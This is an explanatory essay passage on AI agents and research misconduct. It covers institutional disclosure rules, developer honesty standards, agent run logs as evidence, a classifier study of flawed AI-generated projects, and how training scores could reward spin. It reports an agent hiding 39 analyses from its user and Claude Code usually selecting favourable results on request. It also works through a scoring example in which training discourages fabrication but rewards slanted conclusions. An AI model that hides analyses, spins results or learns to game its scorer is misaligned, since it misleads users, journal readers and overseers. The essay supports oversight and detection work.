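Disclosure rules also differ between publishers and institutions. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) gives the background to a second round of consultation, in July, on a common standard. British universities have been slow to write rules for researchers. The UK Committee on Research Integrity's *Review and Analysis of UK Institutional Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) sampled 44 universities and found that only 12 had separate policy or guidance on AI in research. At 27 of the 44, the available guidance covered teaching and student assessment. A researcher at one of these 27 could plausibly say that nobody had told them they needed to read an agent's log.

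### The honesty standards developers set

AI developers have adopted broader standards for their models than the US government has for researchers. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. It also expects Claude to be honest about what it did and did not do. An agent that hid 39 analyses from its user would violate both instructions.

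OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) tells models not to mislead users by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user believes. Securities law treats half-truths similarly, since it also depends on whether the missing information is material. Anthropic's wording addresses spin more directly because it mentions framing. Either company could object if its model described a failed drug to a user as "promising", but the federal definition of misconduct would not cover a researcher who published the same word.

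But these standards mainly protect the people a model is dealing with, and they usually don't include the reader of a journal article. If a researcher asks for a slanted article and gets one, the model has not deceived the researcher. Anthropic does not count persuasive writing as lying when a user has requested it, and OpenAI lets users override its honesty rule with explicit instructions. Readers therefore depend more on the companies' separate rules about harm to third parties, and a model may not treat one optimistic article as harmful.

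The standards are also goals for training, and models don't always meet them. Claude Code, for example, usually gave the desired verdict when a prompt told it to select favourable results. A developer can change the model in response. A misconduct panel cannot hold the researcher to the developer's standard, but a refusal or warning from the model would be good evidence that the researcher knew of the risk.

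### Run logs as evidence

An AI agent's software can automatically log every analysis, whereas most human p-hackers leave no complete record. With a complete log, a panel could count the analyses the agent ran and compare them with those the article reports.

Luo and colleagues measured how much such records help. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 AI-generated projects, half of which had the flaw. They had to insert some of the flaws because the systems rarely or never produced them. An AI classifier was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it read only the final papers, and 74% of the time when it also read the logs and code.

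The classifier caught 32% of the projects that had chosen their results after seeing the test data when it had only the paper, and 67% when it had the full record. But with the full record, it also wrongly flagged 27% of the sound projects. If a journal used it with full records on 1,000 papers, 100 of which had this flaw, it would correctly flag 67 and wrongly flag 243, so only about 22% of its flags would be right. The classifier was a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably do better. Even so, the Office of Research Integrity is right to tell panels, as Ankura reports, that AI detection tools should not be the sole basis for a finding.

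A panel investigating a specific complaint has an easier task than a classifier screening every paper, because it can have an expert read the log, rerun the code and question the author about particular analyses. The panel can't use the log to settle whether leaving out an analysis misled readers, but people disputing that would at least have an agreed list of the analyses that were run.

Logs may help even more with intent. People who search for a significant result themselves can keep their aim private, so a panel is lucky to find an incriminating email, but those who want an agent to do the searching usually have to ask it. If a user tells the agent to find a result below 0.05 and leave out the others, the panel has the user's intention in writing. A user might also ask for hopeful language so that readers overlook the failed main outcome. That prompt would remove most of the difficulty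 of proving intent, but under US rules the panel still could not call the slanted wording falsification.

All this depends on somebody keeping the log. Ankura warns that relevant records may be on personal devices, in temporary chat histories or on other companies' servers, and that the Office of Research Integrity has not specified which AI-generated material researchers should keep. The HHS rule treats deliberately destroyed records as evidence of misconduct, but it may not help a panel if the software automatically deleted the chat a year earlier.

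Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the full logs and code for research that AI systems conduct autonomously. Authors could still rerun an agent and submit only the most favourable log. A university could make this harder by giving researchers access to agents through its own accounts and recording every run. Someone determined to cheat could use a private account, but would find it difficult to explain that as an oversight.

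### What training rewards

Better detection of false statements could also change how models mislead. Developers train models partly by scoring their answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. If the scorer can recognise invented numbers but not slanted conclusions, the model may learn to stop inventing numbers but continue to slant its conclusions.

Suppose a developer scores reports on the failed drug trial from 0 to 10 for how convincing they are, then subtracts 10 points for any false number. An honest report scores 4. A report with invented patients gets 9 for being convincing, but the penalty reduces its score to −1. A report that gives the correct numbers and calls the drug "promising" scores 7. Training an AI on these scores would discourage fabrication but encourage spin, even though the developer wanted to avoid both.

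The example shows how the incentive could work, not that current models have learned to write research reports this way.

Developers could reduce the problem by giving the scorer the agent's log. The scorer could then check whether the report discloses all forty analyses, so developers could penalise a hidden analysis almost as reliably as an invented number. Slanted wording would still be harder to penalise, because the people or models scoring the report would first have to agree on which words were slanted. Developers could avoid some of those disagreements by making the agent define success before it sees any results.
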